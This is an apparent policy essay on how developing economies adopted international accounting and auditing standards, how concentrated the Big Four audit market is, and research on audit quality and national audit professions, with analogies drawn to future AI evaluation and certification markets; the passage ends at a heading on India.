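After the financial crises of the 1990s, the World Bank began reviewing accounting and auditing country by country, under a programme called Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC). Reviewers compared national rules with IFRS and ISA, then examined samples of audited accounts to see whether companies followed the rules. *Implementation of International Accounting and Auditing Standards* (Hegarty, Gielen and Hirata Barros, 2004) draws together the first 38 reviews, all in client countries of the Bank. It gives many examples without naming the countries.

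Governments had often adopted less of the standards than they believed. One country said it required IFRS for all listed companies, but its law referred to a translation of the 1999 version. Another had adopted the standard on consolidated accounts without realising that those accounts must also follow all the other standards. A third required ISA for every statutory audit but had left out the standard on related parties, which covers dealings between a company and the people who control it. Deloitte's list had 92 countries that would permit or require IFRS for at least some listed companies by 2007, but the reviews suggested that far fewer used the full standards.

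Several of the examples describe the same unusual rules for banks, so they appear to come from one country. The law required banks to follow both IFRS and the central bank's regulations. Under IFRS at that time, a bank with a doubtful loan had to estimate what the future repayments were worth and record the shortfall as a loss. The central bank set fixed loss percentages for unsecured loans, based on how late the borrower was: nothing for the first 30 days, 1% from 30 to 90 days, and so on. It wouldn't accept two different profit figures from one bank, so the banks used its percentages in their IFRS accounts.

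The two methods can produce very different loss figures. Suppose a borrower is 60 days late on an unsecured loan of $1 million, and the repayments the bank still expects are worth $700,000 today. The loss is $300,000 under IFRS and $10,000 under the central bank's table.

Nobody could have spotted this by reading the accounts, because the notes described the banks' method in the exact words of the international standard. Local accountants and auditors told the reviewers that such descriptions reflected comments from senior audit partners abroad. Some banks also prepared a second set of accounts under full IFRS, but the national system for checking auditors' work covered only legally required audits, so no inspector looked at the audits of that second set.

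IFRS requires a company to write down a factory that is worth less than its recorded value. In another country, profitable companies did this because it reduced their tax, while loss-making companies generally refused. Auditors who noticed should have qualified their opinion, but they usually only added a paragraph drawing attention to the matter.

Some laws also required more audits than a country could do well. One country of about 10 million people required annual audits of more than 15,000 companies, many of them family firms whose accounts were of little public interest. Reviewers found the audits of small companies were poor. Hegarty and colleagues argue that requiring too much also weakens compliance among large companies, which have the means to follow the rules.

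The main explanation in the reviews is a lack of enforcement. Governments passed laws and the profession trained people, but auditors had few reasons to use what they had learned. Public oversight of auditors was almost absent in the countries reviewed, and banking and securities regulators often lacked the staff or the legal power to check accounts. International audit networks had promised to meet a common quality standard in cross-border audits, but the reviews suggested that many member firms didn't meet it, and some may not have known about the promise.

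The reviews are limited as evidence. Hegarty and colleagues say that the sampled accounts can't represent all companies, and reviewers had no international standard for regulating auditors, so they judged regulators by their own experience. The findings are also more than twenty years old. But Boolaky and Soobaroyen, drawing on World Bank reviews up to 2010, describe the same shortage of qualified people and weak enforcement in countries that had already adopted ISA. IFAC's 2025 report on the Middle East and North Africa, as summarised on the legal news site Mondaq, describes rapid adoption but a continuing need for better oversight and technical capacity.

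### Companies that adopt a label

Companies in the same country can differ in how seriously they take the same standards. In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013) sorted companies that switched to IFRS into "serious" adopters, which switched as part of a wider move towards openness, and "label" adopters, which changed little besides the name of their standards. They then looked at how easily investors could trade the companies' shares and the return investors demanded for holding them.

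Daske and colleagues found that when companies switched voluntarily, serious adopters' shares became easier to trade and their cost of capital fell, while label adopters got neither benefit. The results were similar where the law forced companies to switch. Investors could apparently tell the two groups apart, at least on average. But serious adopters were changing other things about their reporting at the same time, so the standards themselves may explain little of the improvement.

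Investors also seem to distinguish between countries. A research summary from the IFRS Foundation (2012) describes a study in which American mutual funds bought more shares in companies that had to adopt IFRS, but only where the adoption looked credible. Another study in the summary found that foreign investment rose only in countries with both the legal standards and the enforcement. Companies that wanted foreign shareholders therefore had much more to gain from real compliance than a family firm that borrowed from a local bank against its land.

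### Does practice catch up?

Supporters of early adoption can reply that a law is useful even before anyone can follow it properly. Universities can base a syllabus on it, donors know what to fund, and a future regulator has something to enforce. On this view, the World Bank's reviewers looked too early to see these benefits.

IFAC's figures partly support this reply. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of jurisdictions without a quality-review system for auditors fell from 16 to 6, and the number with full disciplinary systems rose from 29 to 46. IFAC names Armenia and Ghana among the countries that made significant progress, with help from donors and new partnerships. Ghana had joined the move to IFRS in 2006, and Armenia's finance minister received a translation of the standards, paid for by the American aid agency, in 2010. If the recent progress is real, enforcement in these two countries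 was still taking shape a decade or more after the rules arrived.

However, these figures show whether a system exists and how it is designed, and are only weak evidence of how many bad audits it catches. Some of the apparent progress also comes from a change in measurement. Full adoption of the education standards doubled from 26 to 52 jurisdictions, partly because IFAC found on closer review that several countries had already adopted more than it had recorded.

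Early adoption may also do harm. Boolaky and Soobaroyen cite a theoretical paper in which Simunic and colleagues conclude that ISA could lower audit quality in countries with weak and poorly enforced laws. Hegarty and colleagues report that one country extended IFRS to all private companies, which raised costs, disrupted corporate tax collection and led to widespread non-compliance. They also mention reforms that began well but collapsed when the first round of funding ran out.

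The best test of whether practice follows the law would compare two World Bank reviews of the same country, about ten years apart, with similar samples of accounts. The Bank planned to update its reviews periodically, so such comparisons are possible in principle. The test would also need a similar country that hadn't adopted the standards, since practice may improve anyway as a country gets richer. Until someone does this carefully, the evidence fits a modest version of the optimistic view, that practice can follow the law but takes many years to do so and depends on continued funding for training and inspection.

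### What this predicts for AI evaluation

Many developing economies will probably have AI rules and certificates before they have people who can test systems against them. India, for example, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 before it could accredit certifiers. Small economies that sell to Europe have much the same reason to copy European AI rules as they had to copy European accounting rules.

If more countries adopt AI rules, the same few established evaluators could get more work, at least until local training catches up. A bank that must produce an AI audit this year can't wait for a local university to train auditors, so it will hire a foreign specialist or the local office of a large network. The large networks already had these offices when IFRS arrived and still have them.

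The banks' copied notes suggest how AI certification in particular could fail. A company could copy its AI risk policy word for word from a template and do little of what the policy describes. An auditor who knew the standard but not much about AI might find nothing wrong with the paperwork. Outdated rules would also do more damage than they do in accounting. Companies could still produce usable accounts from a 2009 translation of IFRS, but safety tests even two years old might miss most of what a current model can do.

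The prediction could fail if the rules don't spread either. Lenders and foreign owners pushed for better accounts because they lose money when accounts are wrong. But the people harmed by a faulty AI hospital tool or welfare score are seldom its investors, and development banks don't yet seem to make independent AI evaluation a binding condition of their loans. There are also fewer standards to adopt, since only management certification has a written standard comparable to ISA.

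AI evaluation could also turn out better than accounting did, if local evaluators appear before the rules do. A university group in Nairobi can test a public chatbot and publish the results without asking permission, as several African and Indian teams have done. AI agents may also supply some of the technical skill that accountants needed years of training to acquire. Neither helps much with a welfare system whose records are held by a ministry, unless a regulator is willing to enforce access to them.

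## Statistics on the Big Four's share and the quality of their audits

The spread of international accounting standards (IFRS) seems to have helped the Big Four. *Government Quality & Auditor Choice* reports that their market share rose with the adoption of IFRS in countries with strong public institutions. If AI rules similarly help a few global evaluators, how much a developing economy should worry depends on the quality of their work. Accounting researchers have long disagreed about whether the best-known firms do better audits.

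### How much of the market the Big Four have

In May 2026 Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each audited 25 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies listed in Britain. EY audited 22, which gave the four firms a combined share of 97%, and smaller firms audited the other three. These figures come from the data company Adviser Rankings and appear in Bloomberg Tax's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026). The HHI is 3 × 625 + 484, plus a few points for the smaller firms, or about 2,360. This is well above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, but it is almost the lowest HHI possible when four firms have 97%, because the four audit nearly equal numbers of companies.

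Smaller audit firms have more success winning smaller clients. The journalist Crump reports that firms outside the Big Four now audit 40% of Britain's public interest entities (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers), up from 22% in 2020. But the Big Four still collect 91% of the fees from this group. If they audit the other 60%, their average audit brings in nearly seven times as much as a smaller firm's. In the FTSE 250, which covers the 250 largest listed companies after the FTSE 100, the smaller firms had 43 clients in 2026, up from nine in 2016.

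The Big Four seem to have given up much of this work willingly. They lost more than half of their UK-listed clients over 20 years while the market value of their clients more than doubled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years (Correct)* (2026). One accountancy supplier told Crump that the Big Four had discouraged some smaller clients and dropped others. All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

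The American market is similar. *Who Audits Public Companies* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the Big Four audit about 90% of the largest listed companies, but only 51% of all registered companies, excluding shell companies set up to buy other businesses.

Figures for developing economies are older and depend heavily on how researchers count. The table shows the percentage of listed companies that used one of the largest networks, of which there were five until Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. The percentages come from the samples in three studies of audit quality: Fan and Wong's *Do External Auditors Perform a Corporate Governance Role in Emerging Markets* (2005); Francis and Wang's *The Joint Effect of Investor Protection and Big 4 Audits* (2008); and Francis, Michas and Seavey's *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings* (2013).

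| Economy | Fan and Wong, 1994–96 | Francis and Wang, 1994–2004 | Francis and colleagues, 1999–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 88% | 46% | 44% |
| Malaysia | 75% | 66% | 53% |
| Thailand | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| Philippines | 61% | 25% | 42% |
| Mexico | – | 76% | 70% |
| Brazil | – | 88% | 51% |
| South Africa | – | 86% | 45% |
| China | – | – | 17% |

Indonesia's share is probably so much higher in the first column because Fan and Wong counted local firms affiliated with a global network. Foreign accounting firms could practise in Indonesia, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand only with local partners, and many of those partners signed audits in their own names. The two later studies left out India, Japan, Pakistan and South Korea, where their database showed almost no Big Four clients because it recorded the affiliates' names.

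A country's share can also jump without any company changing its auditor. In the Philippines, the share rose from 21% in 1994 to 87% in 1996, which Fan and Wong attribute to the large local firm SyCip, Gorres, Velayo joining Arthur Andersen.

The apparent falls in Brazil and South Africa probably also result from the method. Francis and colleagues report much lower figures than Francis and Wang for the United States (61% against 93%) and Britain (50% against 82%), where the Big Four's share did not actually fall that far.

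All three studies count every company equally, so they understate the Big Four's share by market value. If the Big Four audited 45% of South Africa's listed companies, and their average client were worth ten times as much as other auditors' average client (an invented ratio), they would audit 89% of the market by value.

### How researchers measure audit quality

Researchers rarely see an audit, so they look for signs of a bad one in the published accounts. The most common sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow, which arises because profit includes sales that customers haven't paid for yet and allows for costs such as the wear on machines. Managers can use accruals to flatter the accounts, by recording sales early or putting off a loss.

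Francis and Wang decide what is abnormal by comparing each company with its own previous year. If a company had sales of $100 and short-term accruals of $15, they expect accruals of $18 when sales rise to $120. If the company reports $25, the extra $7 is abnormal. They make a similar estimate for wear on equipment and divide the total by the company's assets to make large and small companies comparable.

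A high figure doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since the company may have given its customers longer to pay. But if one group of auditors has clients with consistently lower figures across thousands of otherwise similar companies, those auditors may be stricter. Francis and Wang use two other signs: how often companies report a loss, and how quickly bad news shows up in their profits.

### Whether a global name helps where oversight is weak

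Francis and Wang studied 42 countries from 1994 to 2004, using 57,966 annual company reports in their test of accruals. The Big Four's clients had better accounts in countries with stronger protection for investors, while the quality of accounts checked by other auditors was much the same everywhere. Where protection was very weak, they found no consistent difference between the two groups.

One of their five measures of protection scores a regulator's legal powers from 0 to 1, including its power to punish auditors. The estimated gap in abnormal accruals between Big Four clients and other companies, as a share of assets, is:

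0.007 − 0.023 × score

The United States scores 0.90, so Big Four clients there have abnormal accruals about 1.4% of assets lower than similar companies with other auditors. Egypt scores 0.30, and the gap there is almost exactly zero. (The 0.007 is itself too imprecise to distinguish from zero.)

Francis and Wang think the Big Four have more reputation to lose only where someone is likely to expose and punish a bad audit. This adds a condition to DeAngelo's argument that large auditors are more honest, because a firm with thousands of clients can still safely sign bad accounts in a country where nobody checks.

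The sample covers 42 countries, but it has little evidence from poor ones. The test of accruals uses 17,184 reports from the United States, ten from Egypt and six from Kenya. The scores also measure only the law as written. Kenya's regulator scores 0.70, slightly above Britain's 0.68 and far above Germany's 0.22, but few investors would rank the three that way in practice. The World Bank's reviewers found wide gaps between law and enforcement in countries like Kenya.

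*The Importance of Audit Profession Development in Emerging Market Countries* (Michas, 2011) found that company accounts were better in emerging markets with a more developed audit profession, even after controlling for the rule of law and investor protection, but again only among the Big Four's clients. A global network recruits most of its staff locally, so it may need a good local profession to do good work.

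Smaller studies give mixed results. *The effect of auditor type on audit quality in emerging markets* found that in Egypt between 2011 and 2018, auditors affiliated with a foreign firm did better than those without one, but the Big Four did no better than their counterparts. That might mean foreign training and methods help even when they come from a less famous network. *Earnings Management, Audit Quality and Legal Environment* covers 1,507 company observations in eight emerging economies and reports a significant link between Big Four audits and abnormal accruals only in Brazil and Mexico. With so few observations per country, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

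Audit fees seem to be evidence for the opposite. Francis and Wang discuss a study of 13 countries by Choi, Kim, Liu and Simunic, who found that the Big Four's extra fee was largest where the law was weakest. If clients pay more for better work, the Big Four's advantage in quality should be largest in those countries. But clients might be paying for the name, since a company that wants foreign investors needs a well-known auditor more when those investors don't trust the local courts.

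### Why companies pay for the name

Fan and Wong's study of eight East Asian economies shows who wants that signature. It covers 3,672 annual observations of listed companies from 1994 to 1996. In about half, one owner held at least 30% of the votes. Such an owner can control a company while holding little of it. Suppose a businessman owns 50% of company A, which owns 30% of company B. He controls 30% of the votes in B but has a claim to only 15% of its profits. If he takes $100 from B for himself, he bears only $15 of the loss and other shareholders bear the rest.

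Outside investors know this and pay less for the shares. Fan and Wong asked whether owners tried to reassure them by hiring a famous auditor. Among companies whose largest owner had at least 30% of the votes, the typical chance of using a Big Five auditor was 84%, and it was 88% when the owner's voting power was one standard deviation above average. The pattern was clear in companies that often sold new shares and insignificant in those that seldom did, as one would expect if owners hire the auditor to reassure investors.

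The auditor's name seems to have only partly reassured investors. Among companies with a dominant owner, those more likely to have a Big Five auditor had higher market values, but there was only weak evidence that the auditor reduced the discount for the owner's conflict of interest. Among companies without such an owner, those more likely to have a Big Five auditor had lower market values, which Fan and Wong don't explain.

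In a 2007 study of 39 countries, Choi and Wong found a similar demand for well-known auditors. Companies that issued shares were more likely than others to choose a high-quality auditor, and the difference was greater where the legal system was weak. This is consistent with Francis and Wang, because a company can have a strong reason to hire a well-known auditor in a country where doing so does little to improve its accounts. AI developers and the ministries that buy from them could end up in the same position with well-known evaluators.

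Some companies want lower-quality audits. Fan and Wong cite research finding that many listed companies in China moved to lower-quality auditors after the government made domestic auditors more independent.

### Concentration in 42 countries

Regulators have worried that the Big Four would become careless because they face so little competition. Francis and colleagues tested this on 55,408 annual reports by Big Four clients in 42 countries from 1999 to 2007. They compared each country with itself over time and across industries, so permanent differences between countries can't explain the results.

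The study measures the Big Four's dominance in two ways: their combined share of clients, and how unevenly they divide their work, measured by an HHI that runs from 0.25 for four equal firms to 1 for a single firm. The table shows the estimated change in accruals and profits when each measure moves from low to high. For accruals, the move is from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the change is given as a share of average total accruals. For profits, the move is from one standard deviation below average to one above.

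| Measure | Larger Big Four share | More uneven split among the four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total accruals | 9.8% lower | 3.8% higher |
| Abnormal accruals | 7.3% lower | 3.8% higher |
| Chance of reporting a profit | 2.6% lower | 1.1% higher |

Companies generally prefer not to report a loss, so Francis and colleagues treat a lower chance of reporting a profit as a sign of stricter auditing. On all three measures, accounts were better where the Big Four had more of the market and worse where one or two of them dominated the others. In the more uneven markets, the leader's clients had no worse accounts than its smaller rivals' clients, so weak competition seems to have affected all four firms.

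These effects are small, and the study can't show what caused them. The database also began misrecording auditors in 2005, so the researchers assumed that every company kept its 2004 auditor until 2007. They got similar results using only the 1999–2004 data.

Even so, the study is a reason not to judge a market by its four-firm share. That share is 97% in Britain, but the four firms divide the FTSE 100 about as evenly as they could. Frontier AI testing may turn out to be less evenly divided, with one leader in testing for cyberattack risk, another for biological risk, and no close rival to either.

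### Do better clients choose bigger auditors?

Nearly all this evidence faces the same objection. Large, stable companies tend to hire the Big Four, and they also tend to have smaller abnormal accruals whoever audits them, because one late payment or lost contract matters less to them. The Big Four could therefore look better without doing better work, especially in Britain, where they have spent 20 years shedding smaller clients.

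Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang made the best-known case that the Big Four's apparent advantage in audit quality reflects the kind of clients they have, in *Can Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Differences in Audit-Quality Proxies Be Attributed to Client Characteristics?* (2011). They matched American clients of the Big Four with similar companies that used other auditors, then compared abnormal accruals, the return investors demanded and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. After matching, the Big Four's advantage was no longer significant on any of the three measures.

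DeFond, Erkens and Zhang replied in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* (2017) that the answer depends on how companies are matched. A researcher must choose which characteristics to match on, how close a match must be and how many matches each company gets. They tried 3,000 random combinations of these choices and found a Big Four advantage in most of them, for most measures of quality.

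*Big N Auditors and Audit Quality* (Jiang, Wang and Wang, 2019) studies companies whose smaller auditor was taken over by one of the largest networks, so they got a famous auditor without choosing one. The quality of their audits improved. This is better evidence than matching, though a takeover may also bring new staff and money that a looser affiliation wouldn't.

Matching is also of little use for the very largest companies, because hardly any similar companies use other auditors. The Big Four audit 97 of the FTSE 100, so nobody can observe how a smaller firm would have audited most of them.

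Public inspectors measure audit quality more directly because they read the auditor's files. British inspectors judged about 86% of the largest firms' audits in 2024–25 to be good or in need of only limited improvement, while Crump describes the smaller firms' results as inconsistent. Public inspection was almost absent in the developing economies that the World Bank reviewed, where it would be most useful to know whether the largest firms do better.

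The Big Four probably do somewhat better audits than other firms in countries with strong oversight, but by less than simple comparisons suggest. The evidence for any advantage in countries with weak oversight is poor. Researchers will have the same trouble with AI evaluators, because a developer that hires the strictest one may have been more careful to begin with. A clean record among METR's clients therefore wouldn't show that METR made them safer.

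### One name, many firms

Most countries allow only locally owned firms to practise accountancy, according to a passage from PwC's website quoted by Francis and colleagues. PwC also said on the site that neither the global company nor any member firm was liable for another member's mistakes or controlled that member's professional judgment.

In *An empirical analysis of the global audit market*, Riccardi sorted Big Four auditors into parent firms, affiliates that use the global brand and affiliates that use a local name. Audit fees and quality differed significantly between the three groups. Studies that treat the Big Four as one kind of auditor therefore average over these differences.

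PwC's Indian affiliates had audited the Indian software company Satyam for years when its chairman confessed in January 2009 that roughly $1 billion of cash in its accounts didn't exist. An auditor is supposed to write directly to a client's banks to confirm its balances, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the affiliates had let Satyam's managers control the letters. The SEC concluded that quality control had failed throughout the affiliates, well beyond the Satyam audits.

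In 2011 PwC's Indian affiliates paid $6 million to the SEC and $1.5 million to the American audit inspector, and agreed not to take on new American clients for six months. India's own market regulator didn't act until 2018, when it banned PwC's Indian firms from auditing listed companies for two years. A tribunal overturned the ban in 2019. The American regulators could act because Satyam had shares listed in New York, so a country whose companies list only at home can't count on the SEC to step in.

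PwC's mainland Chinese firm audited Evergrande, a property developer that collapsed under more than $300 billion of debt. China's securities regulator found that Evergrande's main Chinese business overstated its sales by 564 billion yuan (about $78 billion) in 2019 and 2020, largely by recording sales of homes too early. Auditors can check such sales by visiting the buildings, but according to the regulator, 88% of PwC's site-visit records didn't match the real state of the projects, and some homes that the auditors had accepted as ready for delivery were still empty land.

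In September 2024 the Chinese authorities imposed penalties of 441 million yuan (about $62 million) on the firm, suspended it for six months and closed its Guangzhou branch. Many Chinese clients, including Bank of China, had already dropped it. DeAngelo's mechanism worked in the sense that the auditor lost other clients over a bad audit, but only after the fraud had come out, and mostly inside China.

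In both cases the methods were the ordinary ones that any large network teaches. The failures were in the local work of getting an honest answer from a bank or looking at a building. Rich countries have such failures too. KPMG, for example, audited the British construction company Carillion before it collapsed in 2018. But an investor in London who reads a Chinese audit report has little way of knowing how carefully the auditor inspected a building site in Guangdong.

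### The cost of losing one of the four

When there are only four large audit firms, it is also hard to punish them, because companies can't easily do without one. *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) estimates what companies would lose if one closed, using American companies' choices of auditor to work out how much each valued its preferred firm over the alternatives. If Deloitte and a company's second choice charge the same fee, but the company would pay $200,000 more to keep Deloitte, it loses $200,000 of value when Deloitte closes, even if the second choice does a competent job.

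The loss of one Big Four firm would cost American listed companies a total of $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. Weaker competition could also raise audit fees by $300 million to $500 million a year. For comparison, listed companies paid about $11 billion in audit fees in 2010. The estimates don't include any effect on audit quality or the disruption from thousands of companies looking for a new auditor at once.

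The other large accounting firms absorbed Arthur Andersen's clients in 2002. Francis and colleagues' measure of how unevenly the large firms divided the work rose only slightly, from an average of 0.63 before the collapse to 0.66 afterwards. Going from four firms to three would be harder, partly because a firm often can't audit a company that buys consulting from it. A client might find that only one of the remaining three was free to take it on.

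The small number of large audit firms gives the authorities a reason to be lenient with them. In 2005 American prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, three years after an indictment had destroyed Arthur Andersen. A government that relied on one or two frontier evaluators would find it even harder to punish them. If it suspended the only group able to test for biological risks, it would have to delay new models or allow their release without those tests.

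### What a global evaluator's name would be worth

The Big Four already sell AI assurance, so an AI auditor needn't be a new company. If a health ministry in Ghana hired the local office of one of these firms to audit a hospital triage tool, it would probably get tested software, a written method and access to specialists abroad. A development bank would be more likely to accept that office's report than one from an unknown local firm.

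The firm's name wouldn't guarantee that anyone in Accra had checked the tool's records against what happened to the patients. If the audit proved worthless, the ministry might have a claim only against the local office. And the firm would risk little by doing the work badly if no regulator could inspect its files.

The ministry could address some of these problems in its contract. It could require the evaluator to get its data directly from the hospitals, since an evaluator that accepts whatever the vendor sends would repeat the auditors' mistake at Satyam. It could also ask who will do the work and where, make the parent company share liability, and let an outside expert repeat part of the audit.

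The problem is smaller for frontier models. One team in San Francisco or London can test a model for every country that uses it, so readers in Ghana and Washington get the same work. Certification falls somewhere in between, because a certifier's local staff have to visit the client, and the value of the certifier's name depends on the quality of the accreditation body that checks on them.

In the pattern found by Francis and Wang and by Michas, the Big Four did their best work in countries that already had trained specialists and inspectors. If AI evaluation follows the same pattern, a country that hires a global firm will still have to pay to train its own.

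## How five countries tried to build their own auditors

A country can train its own auditors and still lack strong domestic firms, or any say over what its auditors must know. Trinidad and Tobago, Greece, China, India and Rwanda all tried to build a national audit profession, from very different starting points. Their results are easier to compare if we look separately at who does the audits, who owns the firms, and who sets the exams and standards.

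### Trinidad and Tobago kept a British exam

Trinidad was a British colony from 1802 to 1962. In colonies like it, British accountants dominated the profession and shut out almost all local people until after independence. The easiest way in was an exam run from London by the body now called the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA). Candidates could study for it by correspondence and, unlike candidates for the older English institute, didn't need a traineeship with a practising audit firm, which few local people could get.

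Parliament created a national accountancy institute in 1970, and local accountants wanted a national system of training to go with it. *Imperialism and the professions* (Annisette, 2000) describes how that plan failed because of ACCA's ambitions abroad. The institute came to rely on the British exam.

ACCA also had an economic advantage because it could spread the cost of its exams over more candidates. Suppose a set of professional exams costs $2 million a year to write, mark and defend (an invented figure). That is $10,000 each for 200 candidates a year, but $20 each for 100,000. Trinidad and Tobago, with about 1.4 million people, would have had few candidates for its own exams. Its students could also use a British qualification in London or Toronto, whereas a new local one might have been worth little outside the Caribbean.

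A Caribbean-wide exam would have had more candidates, but it hasn't replaced ACCA either. *Imperialism and the integration of accountancy in the Commonwealth Caribbean* (2014) calls ACCA a major obstacle to uniting the region's accounting profession, and blames colonialism for a conflict of interest between two local elites. It concludes that governments in the region would have to legislate.

ACCA also helps to check the work of accountants who have taken its exams. According to the trade magazine The Accountant, the institutes of Barbados, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago brought it in to set up monitoring of audit practices, partly to meet IFAC's requirements for national accountancy bodies. In Trinidad and Tobago, local people now do the audits and are partners in the firms, but ACCA, a British body, decides what they have to know. A national exam would almost certainly have made it harder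 for the auditors to emigrate, but there is little evidence on whether it would have made the audits better or worse.

### Greece opened a protected market

In 1955 the Greek state set up a body of sworn-in auditors, known by its Greek initials as SOL, and gave its members a monopoly on audits required by law. International firms could open offices in Athens, but they could sell only consulting and voluntary audits. In 1992 the government ended the monopoly and replaced SOL with a self-governing institute that the international firms' auditors could join.

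The local auditors nearly regained some of their protection after a socialist government took office in 1993 and tried to reverse part of the reform. *The interplay between professional groups, the state and supranational agents* (Caramanis, 2002) describes how the international firms fought the reversal with support from the European Union and the US government. Greece had the legal power to regulate its own auditors, but it also belonged to a trading bloc that opposed national monopolies.

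The international firms gained work that the law had previously barred them from doing, particularly for large companies. But former members of the old body formed a firm that kept the initials SOL, and it remained one of the largest in Greece. So 37 years of monopoly did produce a local firm that could survive competition, though it has since joined Crowe, an international network outside the Big Four.

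A profession can also remain protected from competition after foreigners have been let in. *Professionalization, sectional interests and politics in the digital era*, a study of the Greek institute's recent history, finds that the institute uses its website to defend self-regulation and its members' monopoly on audits. According to the study, these efforts may mainly serve an elite within the profession, at the expense of other groups.

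Greece has unusually good data on audit quality, because auditors have to report how many hours they work on each audit. In *Audit effort and earnings management* (2008), Caramanis and Lennox examined 9,738 Greek audits from 1994 to 2002 and found that companies whose auditors worked fewer hours were more likely to inflate their profits. If competition drove down fees and auditors responded by cutting hours, opening the market could have made audits worse. But the data start after the monopoly ended, so they can't show whether the old auditors worked more hours.

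### China let the foreign firms in, then made them Chinese

China had to rebuild its audit profession from nothing. Under central planning, the country had not needed independent accountants for about 30 years, and the Cultural Revolution had deprived a generation of normal higher education. Macve (2020), in *Perspectives from mainland China, Hong Kong and the UK*, interviewed senior auditors and regulators about the rebuilding and divides the state's strategy into three stages.

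From 1978 China brought in foreign expertise. In 1992 it allowed the large international firms to form 20-year joint ventures with local firms if they trained Chinese accountants. The local partners were tiny, and many consisted of a single accountant, such as a professor or a former finance official. All of them belonged to government-sponsored bodies.

From 1995 the Chinese state built up the domestic audit profession so that it could compete. It merged two rival institutes into the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants (CICPA), and from 2002 it set up three large national training institutes in Beijing, Shanghai and Xiamen. It also pushed small firms to merge, at first partly by compulsion. Only firms that met the securities regulator's criteria could audit listed companies, and the number licensed to do so fell from 105 in 2002 to 40 in 2014.

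Some of those mergers may have made audits worse. A former regulator told Macve that the government had forced firms together like parents arranging a marriage, and that managers of small firms suddenly had to control risky clients and offices in distant cities. An academic said that some merged firms combined their accounts but remained legally separate, so staff in one office had little reason to care about mistakes made in another. Auditors at the large firms still thought the mergers were necessary, because small firms couldn't afford the training and technology.

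In the third stage the state turned to the Big Four. Their staff were already mostly local. *'Big Four' auditors to get more local hires* (Wei and Hu, 2012) reports that at the end of 2011 about 96% of KPMG's employees in China were local, but half the partners in the Big Four's joint ventures had only overseas qualifications. Most of those partners were from Hong Kong. One critic complained in Beijing Review (2012) that foreign partners controlled the firms while local staff, who held the Chinese licences, took the responsibility.

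When the joint ventures began to expire in 2012, the finance ministry set conditions for their replacements. Partners without the Chinese qualification could hold no more than 40% of the votes at first and 20% by the end of 2017, and the senior partner had to be a Chinese citizen with that qualification, according to China Law & Practice's *Plan for the Localisation and Change of Form* (2012). None of the Big Four had such a senior partner, so the ministry gave them three years to find one.

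The firms mostly responded by promoting local staff and keeping the foreign partners. A firm with 100 partners, for example, might have 50 with only foreign qualifications. If each partner had one vote and nobody left or passed the Chinese exam, the firm would need 250 partners to bring those 50 down to 20% of the votes. It would have to promote 150 people in five years.

*A New Wave of Talent* (Bianchi, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the Big Four with the major Chinese firms from 2005 to 2018. Costa's *China Changes Auditing Rules* reports that the Big Four's clients in the study increased from 153 to 263, while the Chinese firms' increased from 1,011 to 2,405. The Big Four's share of the two groups' clients fell from about 13% to 10%. The extra fee they could charge also shrank, particularly for state-controlled companies.

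The effect on quality was mixed. In some years after the reform, but not others, the chance that a Big Four client would later have to correct its accounts rose from 1.3% to about 4.5%. This result also depended on which companies the researchers used for comparison. Other measures, such as official penalties, didn't get consistently worse, and some improved. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the Big Four maintained quality overall. Their study can't separate the effect of the qualification rule from that of the state's other efforts to help domestic firms.

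The largest Chinese firms have nearly caught up with the Big Four's revenue in China. In 2008 the Big Four's audit income there averaged about 2.4 billion yuan each, 3.6 times the 666 million that The Accountant gave for the next largest firm, Shu Lun Pan, now known as Lixin. In 2024 the average Big Four firm was only 1.2 times as large as Lixin, according to the provisional figures in CICPA's *2024年度会计师事务所综合评价百家排名信息* (2025). The table shows the seven firms with the highest revenue and leaves out sister companies that sell other services.

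| Firm in China | Revenue, billion yuan | Certified accountants | Revenue per accountant, million yuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EY | 6.9 | 1,723 | 4.0 |
| PwC | 6.6 | 1,238 | 5.3 |
| KPMG | 5.2 | 1,320 | 4.0 |
| Deloitte | 4.9 | 1,169 | 4.2 |
| Lixin | 4.7 | 2,495 | 1.9 |
| Pan-China | 3.3 | 2,404 | 1.4 |
| ShineWing | 3.0 | 1,780 | 1.7 |

The Big Four still earn at least twice as much per certified accountant. This is probably partly because they charge higher fees, though they may also employ more juniors per certified accountant.

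These firms are hard to classify as Chinese or foreign. ShineWing is a stand-alone firm that began inside the international firm Coopers & Lybrand. Lixin belongs to the BDO network, but the state counts it as domestic, and one of Macve's interviewees called it "totally independent" of BDO. The Big Four's Chinese firms now have Chinese leaders, yet many officials still think of them as foreign. In 2014, a senior Chinese partner at a Big Four firm expected the new local head to be "senior partner … by title only".

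China's finance ministry tried to help domestic audit firms, but its securities regulator preferred the Big Four for giant state-owned companies listed abroad, because foreign investors trusted those firms. But China got some control over the accounting standards. It has had a member on the international accounting standards board since 2007, and in 2009 the board partly exempted state-owned companies from disclosing their dealings with each other, a change China had sought.

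The domestic industry's growth hasn't been steady. Xinhua's *China's accounting sector records $14.8b revenue last year* (2019) counted 7,862 firms and 109,352 certified accountants in 2018, with revenue of about 100 billion yuan, up from roughly 37 billion in 2011. But in 2026 *Rankings report* quoted the founder of one Chinese firm as saying that demand had weakened, staff were leaving, and many local firms had cut back or closed.

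### India has the accountants but not the large firms

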